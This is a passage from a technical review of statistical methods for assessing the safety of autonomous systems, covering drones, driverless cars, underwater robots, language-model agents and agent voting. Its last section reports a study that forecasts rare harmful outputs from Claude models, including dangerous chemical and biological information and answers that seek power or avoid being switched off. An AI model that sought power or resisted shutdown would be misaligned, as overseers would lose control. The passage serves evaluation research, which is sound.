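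A car this bad crashes about once every 330 miles, so plain simulation would have needed some 33,000 miles to reach an error of 10%. For a car as safe as a human driver, plain simulation would need 33 million miles, so acceleration would save far more simulated miles.

Liu and colleagues keep the crash rate separate from a competency test, in which Autoware passed 6 of 14 skills. It hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases, but this doesn't estimate the risk in real traffic because the test deliberately includes many difficult cases. The test certifies a skill with a stated confidence if the car passes every case. The confidence calculation assumes that a car that passes one case would also pass all those close to it, which could be false because of the abrupt changes described earlier.

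### Correcting a simulator with real runs

All these methods estimate how often a simulated system fails in a simulated world. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the result is meaningful only to the extent that engineers can estimate how real traffic behaves. More simulated runs reduce the random error but not any bias in the simulator.

Engineers can measure that bias by carrying out some runs both in reality and in the simulator. Suppose the company flies the drone 60 times in difficult weather and reproduces each flight in the simulator. The drone fails in both versions of 5 flights, only in reality in 4, only in the simulator in 1, and in neither version of the other 50. The real failure rate is 15% and the simulated one is 10%, so the simulator's figure is too low by 5 percentage points. If the drone then fails on 8% of 10,000 further simulated flights, the corrected estimate is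 13%. In symbols, with *r* and *s* equal to 1 for a real or simulated failure and 0 otherwise,

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-s_i)$$

The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the 60 real flights alone. The company would need about 94 real flights to do as well without the simulator.

How much the simulator helps depends on how well it predicts the outcome of each run. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, scale the simulated results before subtracting them, and show that with the best scaling the variance of the estimate is

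$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where *F* is the real result, *n* is the number of pairs, *k* is the number of extra simulations and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance by 81%, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by only 25%. A simulator with the right average failure rate could still be useless here if it failed on the wrong runs.

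Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested the correction on a robot arm that picks up and moves toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as grasping the object. For one control program, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulations, the average width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved more than 25% of the real trials. For a second program, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was about 20%.

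Without the second program's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about zero and simulation no longer helped. In the case with a correlation of 0.59, adding up to 50,000 simulations narrowed the interval only within the first 5,000. After that, the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

These intervals are guaranteed only if the paired and extra runs come from the same distribution. The researchers had only about 120 real objects, so they took the extra simulated ones from a separate library and removed those unlike anything in the real set. If the library's objects were easier to pick up, the correction would not remove the resulting bias.

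Paired runs can correct an average score, but they are much less useful for estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million failure. If the drone completed all 60 flights in both versions, the measured correction would be zero, yet a drone with a 5% failure rate has a 4.6% chance of 60 clean flights. Sixty pairs are therefore too few to confirm a simulated failure probability of one in a million. Luo and colleagues say that rare extremes are not the focus of their method. Engineers could instead compare a quantity that every run provides, such as the smallest time to collision, but they would then have to establish how it relates to the probability of a crash.

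### Testing by scenario or by mile

Developers often prefer to test selected situations, such as a child running into the road, rather than accumulate ordinary miles. In a 2025 paper on this practice, Zhao and colleagues propose measuring risk as the probability of failure per scenario (pfs). This is the failure probability θ with each scenario counted as one trial. As before, an assessor can estimate it from selected scenarios by weighting them to match actual use.

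They also compare how well the two kinds of testing remove faults. In the simplest model, a car has one fault that causes failure with probability *q* per random scenario, and developers fix it completely if a test reveals it. After *t* tests, the expected remaining pfs is

$$q(1-q)^t \quad\text{for mile-based testing,}\qquad q\prod_{i}(1-d_i)^{t_i}\quad\text{for scenario-based testing}$$

where *tᵢ* is the number of tests of scenario type *i* and *dᵢ* is the chance that each one reveals the fault.

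Suppose there are 20 types of scenario, and a fault makes the car fail in 4% of scenarios of one type. Scenario-based testing with 50 tests of each type, or 1,000 in total, has an 87% chance of finding the fault. If that type makes up 0.5% of real driving scenarios, 1,000 scenarios drawn at random from real driving have only an 18% chance of finding it. If it makes up 20%, they are almost certain to find it. The two methods are equally likely to find the fault when the type makes up about 5% of real scenarios. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither kind of testing is always better.

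These counterexamples are enough to support the conclusion, but not to choose between the methods for a particular car. The model assumes that a repair never introduces a new fault. In this example, it also assumes that tests of a given type are as likely to reveal the fault as real driving of that type, although developers usually try to choose harder cases. Zhao and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept and did not test it on a real car.

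### Risk Estimation Fidelity

The same paper proposes a way to certify a simulator, called Risk Estimation Fidelity (REF). A simulator qualifies if, with a chosen confidence, its estimated pfs is within a tolerance ε of the estimate from real scenarios:

$$\Pr\left(|\hat\theta_s-\hat\theta_r|\le\varepsilon\right)\ge 1-\alpha$$

In Zhao and colleagues' invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They calculate an 83% probability that the underlying rates are within 2 percentage points of each other, short of the required 95%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises the probability to 91%, mainly because the simulated rate happens to move closer to the real one. If it had stayed at 2.25%, the probability would have been 84%. They then improve the simulator, which gives a simulated rate of 2.9%, just close enough to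 the real rate to meet the 95% requirement.

Another 50,000 simulated scenarios give a narrow interval for the simulated rate. Widening it by the tolerance produces a 90% confidence interval of 0.7% to 5.0% for the real rate. The 500 real scenarios alone give an interval of about 2.1% to 4.7%, so in this example using the certified simulator makes the estimate less precise.

The procedure also allows engineers to keep adjusting the simulator until it passes, just as the drone company restarted its count after every failure. If they compare it with the same 500 real scenarios each time, they may fit it to chance features of that sample. Using a fresh set of real scenarios for the final check would avoid this. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation does not hold when failures are very rare, and suggest treating the two kinds of simulator error differently, since a missed hazard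 is much worse than a false alarm.

### What a billion simulated miles can support

If a car drives a billion simulated miles without a crash, and the miles follow the simulator's own traffic profile, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that its crash rate in the simulator is below 3 per billion miles. Applying that figure to real roads requires a separate argument that the simulator includes the hazards that matter and represents them well enough.

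Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the simulator leaves out a hazard that would make the car crash once in every 10 million real miles. That possibility adds 10 crashes per billion miles to the expected real rate, over three times the limit from the simulation. Another billion simulated miles would not change this, because the simulator would still leave out the hazard. Ten million real miles without such a crash would reduce the probability that the hazard exists and is missing from the simulator from 10% to about 4%.

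## Carrying evidence over to new versions, places and missions

Even a record of ten million real miles can become outdated when the company that drove them updates the car's software, moves it to another city or gives it a different job. The company must then decide how much weight to give the old record.

If the operating conditions change only in frequency, the company can reweight its old results, as with the drone's missions. A new place may also change how difficult a condition is, since fog over a harbour full of masts is harder to fly through than fog over a field. A software update can raise or lower the failure rate in every condition. The Waymo update, for example, led some cars to drive past stopped school buses.

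A Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a driverless vehicle designed for well-marked American roads that is later needed in Britain. Reweighting data from American miles cannot show how it drives on the left. The guidebook also points out that soldiers have often found new uses for their equipment. For example, crews learned to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. An autonomous system may have no operator to make such adjustments, so testers have to find out whether the system itself can cope with the new mission.

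According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, assessors tend either to count all the old evidence or to throw it all away. Counting everything can make them overconfident, and discarding everything wastes costly tests.

### How sure one is that the new version is no worse

Zhao and colleagues offer a middle course in their 2020 study, by extending conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to two unknown failure rates. The assessor keeps the earlier beliefs about the old version, including a confidence *a* that it meets the engineering goal ε, and adds one about the new version:

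$$\Pr(\theta_{new} \le \theta_{old}) = \varphi$$

The same mathematics applies if "old" and "new" are two cities instead of two versions.

As before, the calculation searches for the least favourable prior that fits these beliefs. Suppose *a* is 90% and φ is 80%, and picture 1,000 cars that each receive an update. The old version is good in 900 of them, and the update makes things worse in 200. In the worst case, all 200 harmful updates go to good cars, because an update that harms a bad car doesn't affect whether the new version meets the claim. That leaves three groups:

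- 700 cars are good before and after the update, and only just meet the goal both times.
- 100 cars are bad before and after, and only just violate the claimed limit *p*.
- 200 cars were almost perfect before, with a failure rate at the floor *p*ₗ, and now just violate the limit.

The last group causes the trouble, because clean miles with the old version can't expose it. After *m* clean miles with the old version and *n* with the new one, the probability that the new version meets the limit is at least

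$$\frac{(a+\varphi-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{m+n}}{(a+\varphi-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{m+n}+(1-a)(1-p)^{m+n}+(1-\varphi)(1-p_l)^{m}(1-p)^{n}}$$

If *a* and φ add up to 1 or less, the worst-case probability is zero whatever the record.

With the earlier figures for fatal crashes, 69 million clean miles gave 95% confidence that the old version was at least as safe as a human driver. About 695 of the 700 cars in the first group would complete that distance without a death, along with 47 of the 100 in the second and all 200 in the third. The probability that the new version is as safe as a human driver is therefore only 74%, and it has to drive further to reach 95%:

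| Confidence that the new version is no worse (φ) | New miles needed with no old record | New miles needed after 69 million clean old miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | none |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million |
| 90% | 144 million | 117 million |
| 80% | 194 million | 177 million |

Zhao and colleagues give the last figure as around 170 million, apparently read from a graph. The first column of mileages and the row for 90% come from applying their formula.

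One percentage point of doubt about the update adds 19 million miles to the driving required. A doubt that small is also hard to justify. A company that started from a uniform prior and had only its past updates as evidence would need 98 harmless ones in a row to put the chance that the next is harmful at 1%. It would also have to know that those updates were harmless, and fatal crashes are too rare to show this. Zhao and colleagues suggest building confidence with accelerated simulation before each release, libraries of tests that every version must pass, and safety constraints on what the software can learn.

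### An apparent paradox

At 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice the mileage the old one did, even though the old one has a clean record and the new one is probably no worse. An assessor might reasonably ask why they shouldn't disregard the old version's record and test the new one from scratch.

Zhao and colleagues reply that discarding knowledge may be unwise, although comparing the results with and without it can be informative. They also point out that the assessor started out 90% confident that the old version met the goal, but starts with only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

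The table supports this reply. Together, the two beliefs guarantee only 70% confidence that the new version meets the goal. Starting from that confidence without the old record, the new version would need 194 million miles, so the old miles save 17 million. If the assessor had separate evidence for 90% confidence in the new version's design, they could indeed ignore the old miles and need only 69 million new ones.

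### When a long clean record makes things worse

More clean miles with the old version can increase the testing the new version needs. With φ at 80%, the required new mileage is lowest, at 161 million miles, when the old version has 358 million clean miles. It rises to 258 million when the old version has 10 billion. With φ at 99%, the new version needs no testing if the old one has between about 93 million and 14 billion clean miles, but needs testing again if the old one has more.

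Zhao and colleagues call such a record "too good to be true". The same thing happens with the drone after far fewer flights. Suppose its engineers are 90% confident that the old software met a goal of failing on at most 1% of flights in one condition, and 90% confident that the new software is no worse. They haven't flown the new software yet, and want to know whether it meets the customer's 5% limit.

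| Clean flights with the old software | Worst-case confidence in the new software |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 30 | 83% |
| 100 | 74% |
| 200 | 52% |

The first 30 flights help because they make it less likely that the old software was bad. But software that fails on 1% of flights has only a 13% chance of completing 200 flights without a failure, so a record that long suggests that the old software was much better than its goal. In the worst case, the drones whose old software was almost perfect are exactly the ones that the update made worse.

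Few engineers would believe this, and they may be able to rule it out with evidence. If they can show that no update makes a drone more than six times as likely to fail, confidence after 200 flights is 85% instead of 52%. When this method gives a strange answer, the assessor should look for a justified belief they forgot to state, because the old record may be good evidence.

### From winter to summer

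*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* applies the method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. Here φ is 90%, based partly on road data in which difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because summer could still be more dangerous if the car handles rain well and low sun badly.

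The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season separately, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and wants to claim that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* reports a worst-case confidence in that claim of 84.4% with no winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. It treats those 1,000 winter scenarios as equivalent to about 120 summer ones.

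These confidences are too high to be worst cases. With no winter evidence, the formula for a single system gives 82.7%. With 1,000 clean winter scenarios, at least one prior that fits all the stated beliefs gives 84.7%. Under that prior, the car has a 10% chance of being practically flawless in winter but just missing the limit in summer. The winter record therefore adds at most 2 percentage points, the same gain as about 160 more summer scenarios. It still seems plausible that roughly eight old scenarios are worth one new one.

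### After many updates

Small doubts add up when a company releases one version after another. If each of ten updates is 99% likely to be harmless, the tenth version could be as little as 90% likely to be no worse than the original. With 69 million clean miles on the original, that raises the new miles required from 19 million to 117 million.

Comparing the latest version directly with the original avoids some of this loss. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a paper on self-modifying systems, calculates a lower bound on total improvement in two ways. The first adds up a separate bound for every accepted change, so the margins for error accumulate. The second compares the current system with the original on the same stored tests and needs only one margin. That margin has to be somewhat wider to allow for the many versions the process could have produced, but the bound can still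 be much tighter after several changes.

A company also needs to know which of its claims an update affects. A change to how the drone handles gusts may not affect claims about its battery. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose linking each safety claim to the models and tests behind it. After an update, engineers would class every claim as valid, invalid or uncertain, then renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, taking account of cost and importance to safety. They illustrate the framework with a robot that inspects nuclear sites, but have so far built only the part used during design.

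Some systems keep learning in use, so they change even without a new release. The Department of Defense warns that test results describe such a system only as it was when tested. In its hypothetical example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could cause trouble on brown ground elsewhere. A system that spends most of its time in easy conditions may also lose what it learned about rare but important ones. Software agents that accumulate memories raise a similar difficulty.

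### Can a trend support a safety claim?

If each version of a system has been better than the last, testers can extend the trend to predict how the next one will perform. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends using performance growth curves for this. Testers choose measures such as major failures, losses of control or wrong decisions, plot them over time and fit a statistical curve. They can then estimate when the system will be good enough, or notice that it is falling behind. The department warns that a badly chosen model gives unreliable results, and that most models don't account for changes in the environment.

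Zhao and colleagues agree that such curves are useful for planning road tests but argue against basing safety claims on them. They have doubts about counting human takeovers, and they also worry that if an update makes the system worse, the forecast won't change until the next failure.

Suppose four versions of the drone's software needed 8, 4, 2 and 1 takeovers per 1,000 flights. Extrapolating the trend gives 0.5 for the fifth. If there is a 10% chance that the fifth version is a setback and needs 4, the expected rate is 0.85, which is 70% above the trend. With a setback, the first takeover would come after about 250 flights on average. Discovering the problem this way is tolerable if a safety pilot is watching, but not if the first sign is a crash.

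Better driving software also changes which emergencies reach the car's separate safety system, so that system's success rate may change too. A company judged on its takeover rate has an incentive to reduce takeovers even if that doesn't reduce danger.

The two positions are compatible for most purposes. A company can use a growth curve to decide when to book the test range. Before releasing a version, it needs results from that version or a justified value of φ that connects it to an older one. Zhao and colleagues would allow a trend to support a safety claim if someone could show that every update makes the system more reliable, but they say that no one has yet invented such an argument and that it may be impossible.

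### Deployment in stages

A company can also start with a small service and use each period of safe operation to support a limited prediction about the next. Salako and Muhammad describe a version of this by Bishop and others, called "confidence bootstrapping". It uses conservative Bayesian inference to put a lower bound on the probability of operating without failure for a stated future period (the "confidence horizon"). As the failure-free record grows, either the bound rises or the company can cover a longer period at the same risk.

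Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the drone fails so rarely that the risk is negligible over its whole service life, and has no idea how often it fails otherwise. Before the first flight, the worst-case probability of completing any number of flights without a failure is 90%. After a clean record, it depends on how far ahead the assessor looks:

| Length of the next stage | Worst-case probability of no failure |
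|---|---|
| A tenth of the clean record | 99.6% |
| The same as the clean record | 97.4% |
| Ten times the clean record | 92.7% |

The company could therefore fly 100 times, then another 100, then 200, with each stage after the first doubling the record at a risk of at most 2.6%. With a uniform prior, the chance of doubling a long clean record is only about one half. The difference comes entirely from the 90% belief. With a 50% belief, the figure in the middle row would be 83%.

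The first stage carries the greatest risk, up to 10%, so it should be small and be held where a crash would do little harm. Stages don't improve a bad drone, but its faults will probably show up while few are flying, provided the company stops when one fails.

The calculation also depends on each stage resembling the last. If the second stage adds fog or a software update, the clean record counts only as far as the assessor can justify φ. The Department of Defense's task-based certification suits this kind of expansion because testers approve one task at a time and withhold approval where the evidence is too weak. The drone could start by inspecting bridges on clear days while tests in fog continue.

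### Updating during a mission

A robot that is out of contact with its operators may have to revise its own probabilities as it works. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this and tests it on a simulated underwater vehicle. The vehicle inspects the chains that hold floating wind turbines in place, and cleans them with a water jet if marine growth hides them. A cleaning attempt can succeed, fail or, very rarely, cause catastrophic damage. After a failure, the vehicle can try again or move on to the next chain.

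The researchers represent the mission as a continuous-time Markov chain, which is a set of states, such as "inspecting" or "cleaning", with a rate for each possible move from one state to another. What happens next depends only on the vehicle's current state. If several events could end an attempt at cleaning, the chance that a particular one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of their rates.

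The vehicle estimates the rates of regular events, such as failed attempts, using the earlier weighted average of expected and observed rates. Experts disagree, so the method takes a range for the expected rate and another for the weight of their opinion, measured in hours of observation, and calculates the lowest and highest estimates. Suppose the experts expect 0.5 to 1 failed attempts per hour of cleaning, and their opinion is worth 10 to 20 hours. If the vehicle has 4 failures in 5 hours, which is within the expected range, the range narrows to 0.56 to 0.96. If it has 12, the range moves up and widens to 0.88 to 1.47. The wider range is a warning that the observations conflict with the experts' expectations.

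To calculate the mission's chance of success from the rates, suppose the rate of successful cleaning is between 0.5 and 1 per hour. After 4 failures in 5 hours, the chance that an attempt succeeds is at least 0.5/(0.5 + 0.96), or 34%, and at most 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64%. With two attempts allowed, the vehicle has between a 57% and an 87% chance of cleaning the chain. After 12 failures, its chance with two attempts is between 44% and 78%. The real model has many more states, so a program called a model checker calculates the bounds.

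Catastrophic damage needs a different estimate because the vehicle will probably never observe it. The researchers use a relative of CBI for this. The assessor gives probabilities for a few ranges of the damage rate, and the method finds the lowest and highest estimates that fit. In settings close to theirs, the assessor is 88% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100 million per hour, gives 10% to rates between that and 1 in 10 million, and sets no upper limit on the rate for the remaining 2%. After ten hours without damage, the highest estimate is about 1 in 1,300 per hour, and because the mission is so short, nearly all of that estimate comes from the 2%.

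The vehicle repeats the whole calculation before each cleaning attempt to find the plan that cleans the most chains while keeping the probability of catastrophic failure below 5% and leaving enough energy to finish. At the third of six chains in the demonstration, all eight possible plans were acceptable at first. The first attempt failed, which used energy and made cleaning look harder, leaving seven acceptable plans. A second failure left five, and the third attempt succeeded.

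The mission was simulated, so it shows that the method can steer a robot but not how often the 5% limit would hold at sea. Engineers must also build the Markov model by hand, and the number of plans doubles with every extra chain.

An earlier study, *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018), allows a comparison with known answers. It simulated an underwater vehicle that has to find and turn a valve, sometimes in muddy water, and used 49 missions to set the priors for a fiftieth. Before that mission began, the estimated probability was between 85.7% and 96.1% for success and between 0.08% and 0.16% for catastrophic failure.

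The researchers chose the true probabilities for the simulation, so we can check the estimates behind these figures. Their worst-case estimate of the chance of catastrophic failure from an unsafe state was about three times the true value, so it erred on the safe side. Six of the seven ranges for other events contained the true value, at least to the reported precision. The seventh ran from 0.0014 to 0.0032, above the true value of 0.001. The ranges show how much the estimates depend on the choice of prior, but they don't account for sampling variation, so the bounds on mission success have no stated probability of being correct.

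## Language-model agents

The engineers of the underwater vehicle could list every state their model needed, such as "inspecting" or "cleaning". Listing the states is much harder for an agent built on a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text. The agent takes instructions in ordinary language and works through a long series of actions, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages, and each action can depend on everything before it.

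Suppose the drone company uses such an agent to plan its inspections. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up the weather forecast and airspace notices, and books flights. An email can contain anything, so the company can't list the agent's operating conditions in a short table, as it can for the drone. A job might take 50 actions. If each action had an independent 1% chance of ruining the job, the agent would complete only 61% of jobs. But the actions are not independent, because the agent may notice a mistake and correct it, or build on it in later actions. It is therefore safer to count whole jobs than single actions, but 1,000 logged actions then make up only 20 trials.

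### Dividing up the tasks

In a simpler case, the model starts each task in a new session and carries over no information from the others. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability for this case as the probability that the model completes its next *n* tasks without a failure, under a stated operational profile. They divide the tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. They assume that results in one domain are not evidence about another. Within a domain, results from one subdomain affect the estimates for the others through the mean μ and clustering number ν described earlier.

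The method gives μ a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior and ν a gamma prior with parameters *c* and *d*. The assessor states a range for each of these four parameters. A computer repeats the calculation for many combinations of values from these ranges and outputs the lowest and highest answers.

An assessor who translates an opinion into ranges for *a* and *b* should check the combinations as well as the separate ranges. In one example, an assessor expects the model to succeed on 80% to 90% of tasks, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues represent with *a* between 8 and 18 and *b* between 2 and 4. The expected success rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so *a* = 8 with *b* = 4 gives 67%. This errs on the cautious side but is well below what the assessor believes.

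The researchers tried the method on four models available in 2025, using standard test questions. The profile mattered far more for some models than for others. GPT-4o answered 91% of yes-or-no reading questions correctly but only 55% of questions from high-school reading exams, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. If exam questions rose from 10% to 90% of use, GPT-4o's success rate would fall from 87% to 59%, and Sonnet's from 89% to 85%.

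Weighting the four question sets by size gives Sonnet a success rate of about 81%, and so a 12% chance of getting ten questions right in a row. The paper ranks GPT-4o second overall, with an expected success rate of at least 80%. This looks like an error, because the accuracies it lists for GPT-4o average 68% with the same weights, which is the lowest average of the four models.

The method is not clearly more accurate than simpler ones. In a simulation with a known success rate of 58.6%, 1,900 test tasks and the correct profile, an ordinary calculation with uniform priors was off by 0.8 percentage points. The new method was off by 0.4 to 1.2 points, depending on the prior. It does let the assessor measure how much the estimate depends on the prior, which was not much in this simulation.

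In another experiment, Sonnet solved 47.1% of 257 programming tasks at the first attempt and 49.4% within three attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved 85% within three attempts. The model evidently kept failing on the same tasks. Testers who run one task many times therefore learn a lot about that task but little about the others.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also examined memory by asking 300 questions in one continuous session. They recalculated reliability assuming that the accumulated history raised accuracy on those questions from 91.5% to 94% or 94.5%, and the overall estimates shifted smoothly. But this changes only the success rate and doesn't test what happens if failures cluster, as they would if an early misunderstanding spoiled every later job in a session. Suppose the company logs 30 sessions of 10 jobs each,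 and outcomes within a session have a correlation of 0.2. The 300 jobs then provide about as much information as 107 independent ones. The researchers warn against applying their method to agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools.

### Several agents and a vote

*More Agents, More Reliable?* applies the method to a multi-agent system that looks up the official hazard statements for a chemical. One agent finds the substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, a second captures it as images, and a third reads the statements. The researchers replaced the third agent with three agents built on different models and kept each statement that a majority of them reported.

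If the three agents fail independently with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, and the vote fails whenever at least two of them do, it fails with probability

$$\Phi = q_1q_2+q_1q_3+q_2q_3-2q_1q_2q_3$$

Three agents that each fail on 10% of tasks would together fail on only 2.8%. When the agents are unequal, however, the two weaker ones can outvote the best one. The formula can be rearranged to show that the vote beats the best agent, with failure probability *q*₁, only if

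$$\frac{q_1}{1-q_1} > \frac{q_2}{1-q_2}\times\frac{q_3}{1-q_3}$$

For substances with several hazard statements, the best agent failed in none of 70 runs, while the two weaker agents failed in 10% and 43% of runs. Given the weaker agents' failure rates, the vote would improve on the best agent only if the best agent failed in more than about 8% of runs.

Shared errors reduce the benefit further. Agents built on different models may still have the same instructions, the same source document and much of the same training data. The study assumes that a fraction γ of the best agent's failures has a common cause that defeats all three agents at once. It also allows the program that counts the votes to fail, with probability θ_V. The system's failure probability is then

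$$\theta_{sys}=\theta_V+(1-\theta_V)\left[\gamma q_1+(1-\gamma q_1)\,\Phi'\right]$$

where Φ′ is the chance that at least two agents fail for separate reasons. With a perfect vote counter and three equally good agents, the formula gives these results:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Vote fails, if each agent fails on 10% | Vote fails, if each agent fails on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.03% |
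| 10% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 0.51% |
| All | 10% | 1% |

A small share of common-cause failures weakens majority voting most when the agents are reliable. If three agents each fail on 1% of tasks, voting reduces failures by a factor of 34 when the failures are independent, but only by a factor of 8 when 10% of them have a common cause. Adding agents doesn't remove common-cause failures. If each agent fails on 10% of tasks, going from three agents to five reduces the vote's failure rate from 2.8% to 0.9% when failures are independent, but only from 5.8% to 5.1% when half of them have a common cause. A faulty vote counter can also cancel the benefit of voting, which happens with three independent agents that each fail on 10% of tasks if the counter fails on about 7.4%.

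The researchers tested each agent ten times on each of nine substances. They assumed that 20% of real requests would be for substances with a single hazard statement, which no agent got wrong, and 80% for substances with several. The ranges below show how the expected failure probability varies with the prior. They are not confidence intervals.

| System | Failures, several statements | Failure probability, counting every run | Failure probability, counting each substance once |
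|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 / 70 | 0.05–3.6% | 0.4–34% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 / 69 | 8.2–12.6% | 12–42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 / 70 | 34–38% | 33–56% |
| Vote, predicted from the three agents | | 3.6–6.2% | 5–41% |
| Vote, measured | 1 / 70 | 1.2–5.0% | 0.4–32% |

The vote clearly protects a buyer who would otherwise have chosen the worst agent. It is unclear whether the vote is better or worse than the best agent, because the agents tended to fail on the same substances every time, so the evidence is closer to nine trials per agent than to 90. If each substance is counted once, the ranges for the best agent and the vote overlap almost completely.

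Uncertainty about usage mattered less than the shortage of tests. Letting the share of single-statement substances be anywhere from 5% to 35% widened the vote's predicted range from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the top of the predicted range by only about one point. This offers limited reassurance because γ is a share of the best agent's failures, which were very rare, so the model leaves almost no room for errors that only the two weaker agents share. If every failure of the middle agent had coincided with one of the worst agent's, the vote would have failed in 10% of runs on substances with several statements. None coincided, although independence would predict about three. But the middle agent's failures all came from one substance and the worst agent's from three others, and with seven substances there is a 4 in 7 chance of no overlap by chance alone.

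The vote failed only once, for a different reason. A call to one model was lost, so the other two agents had to agree, but one of them left out a statement. The formula for three agents does not cover this fallback, so an assessor would have to model and test it separately.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Some harmful behaviour may also be too rare to appear in any of a company's tests. After 1,000 test queries without a harmful reply, the company can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 queries produce one, but a service that handles a million queries could still produce thousands of harmful replies.

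*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmless reply a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. The elicitation probability therefore gives more information about a query than a single reply does, because it can distinguish between two queries that both got harmless replies but differ in how likely they are to get a harmful one.

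They then study how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that one query in *n* exceeds. Their forecast assumes that, for large *n*,

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

The constants *C* and *k* come from fitting a straight line to the ten highest test results, after taking a double logarithm of the probabilities. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reason to expect such a line for many kinds of data.

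Suppose one test query in 100 has a probability *Q* above 0.01% of eliciting the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The value of −ln *Q* has then fallen by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in rarity, it will be 5.18 for one query in 10,000 and 3.89 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should then produce the behaviour about 2% of the time.

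The forecast is sensitive to the few results that determine the line. If the one-in-1,000 level had been 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the same calculation would give 6%, and a level of 0.05% would give 0.6%. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the line steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that chance features of the test set still affect it.

A small risk per query can also become a large risk over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the probability of at least one harmful reply would be about 63%. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the overall risk could be high even when no single query was especially dangerous.

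### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers first tried to forecast how likely several Claude models were to give harmful information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability that any single query would elicit a harmful output in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could read directly from the model's calculations.

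The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the results instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

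In a more realistic but smaller test, the researchers generated at least 100 replies to each query and checked whether each one contained a key term from the harmful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

They also looked at choices that would give the model more power or keep it from being switched off. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a medical assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions under them. Forecasts of the highest probability of an unwanted answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the small test made the unwanted answer more likely than not, and in those cases the average errors rose to 14 and 18 points. A model's answer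 to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it would do during a long job.

All of this assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as later use. Attackers who learn from failed attempts would break that assumption. The sample must also be large enough to reach the part of the distribution where the line holds. If one email in 50,000 contained a phrase that always made the planning agent fail, a sample of 1,000 emails would have a 98% chance of missing it, and the other results might show no sign of it. The experiments extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many queries, and the forecasts had no margins of error. Measuring an elicitation probability for an agent would also take a lot of computation, because the whole job must be repeated. Repeating each of 1,000 jobs 100 times would take 100,000 runs.

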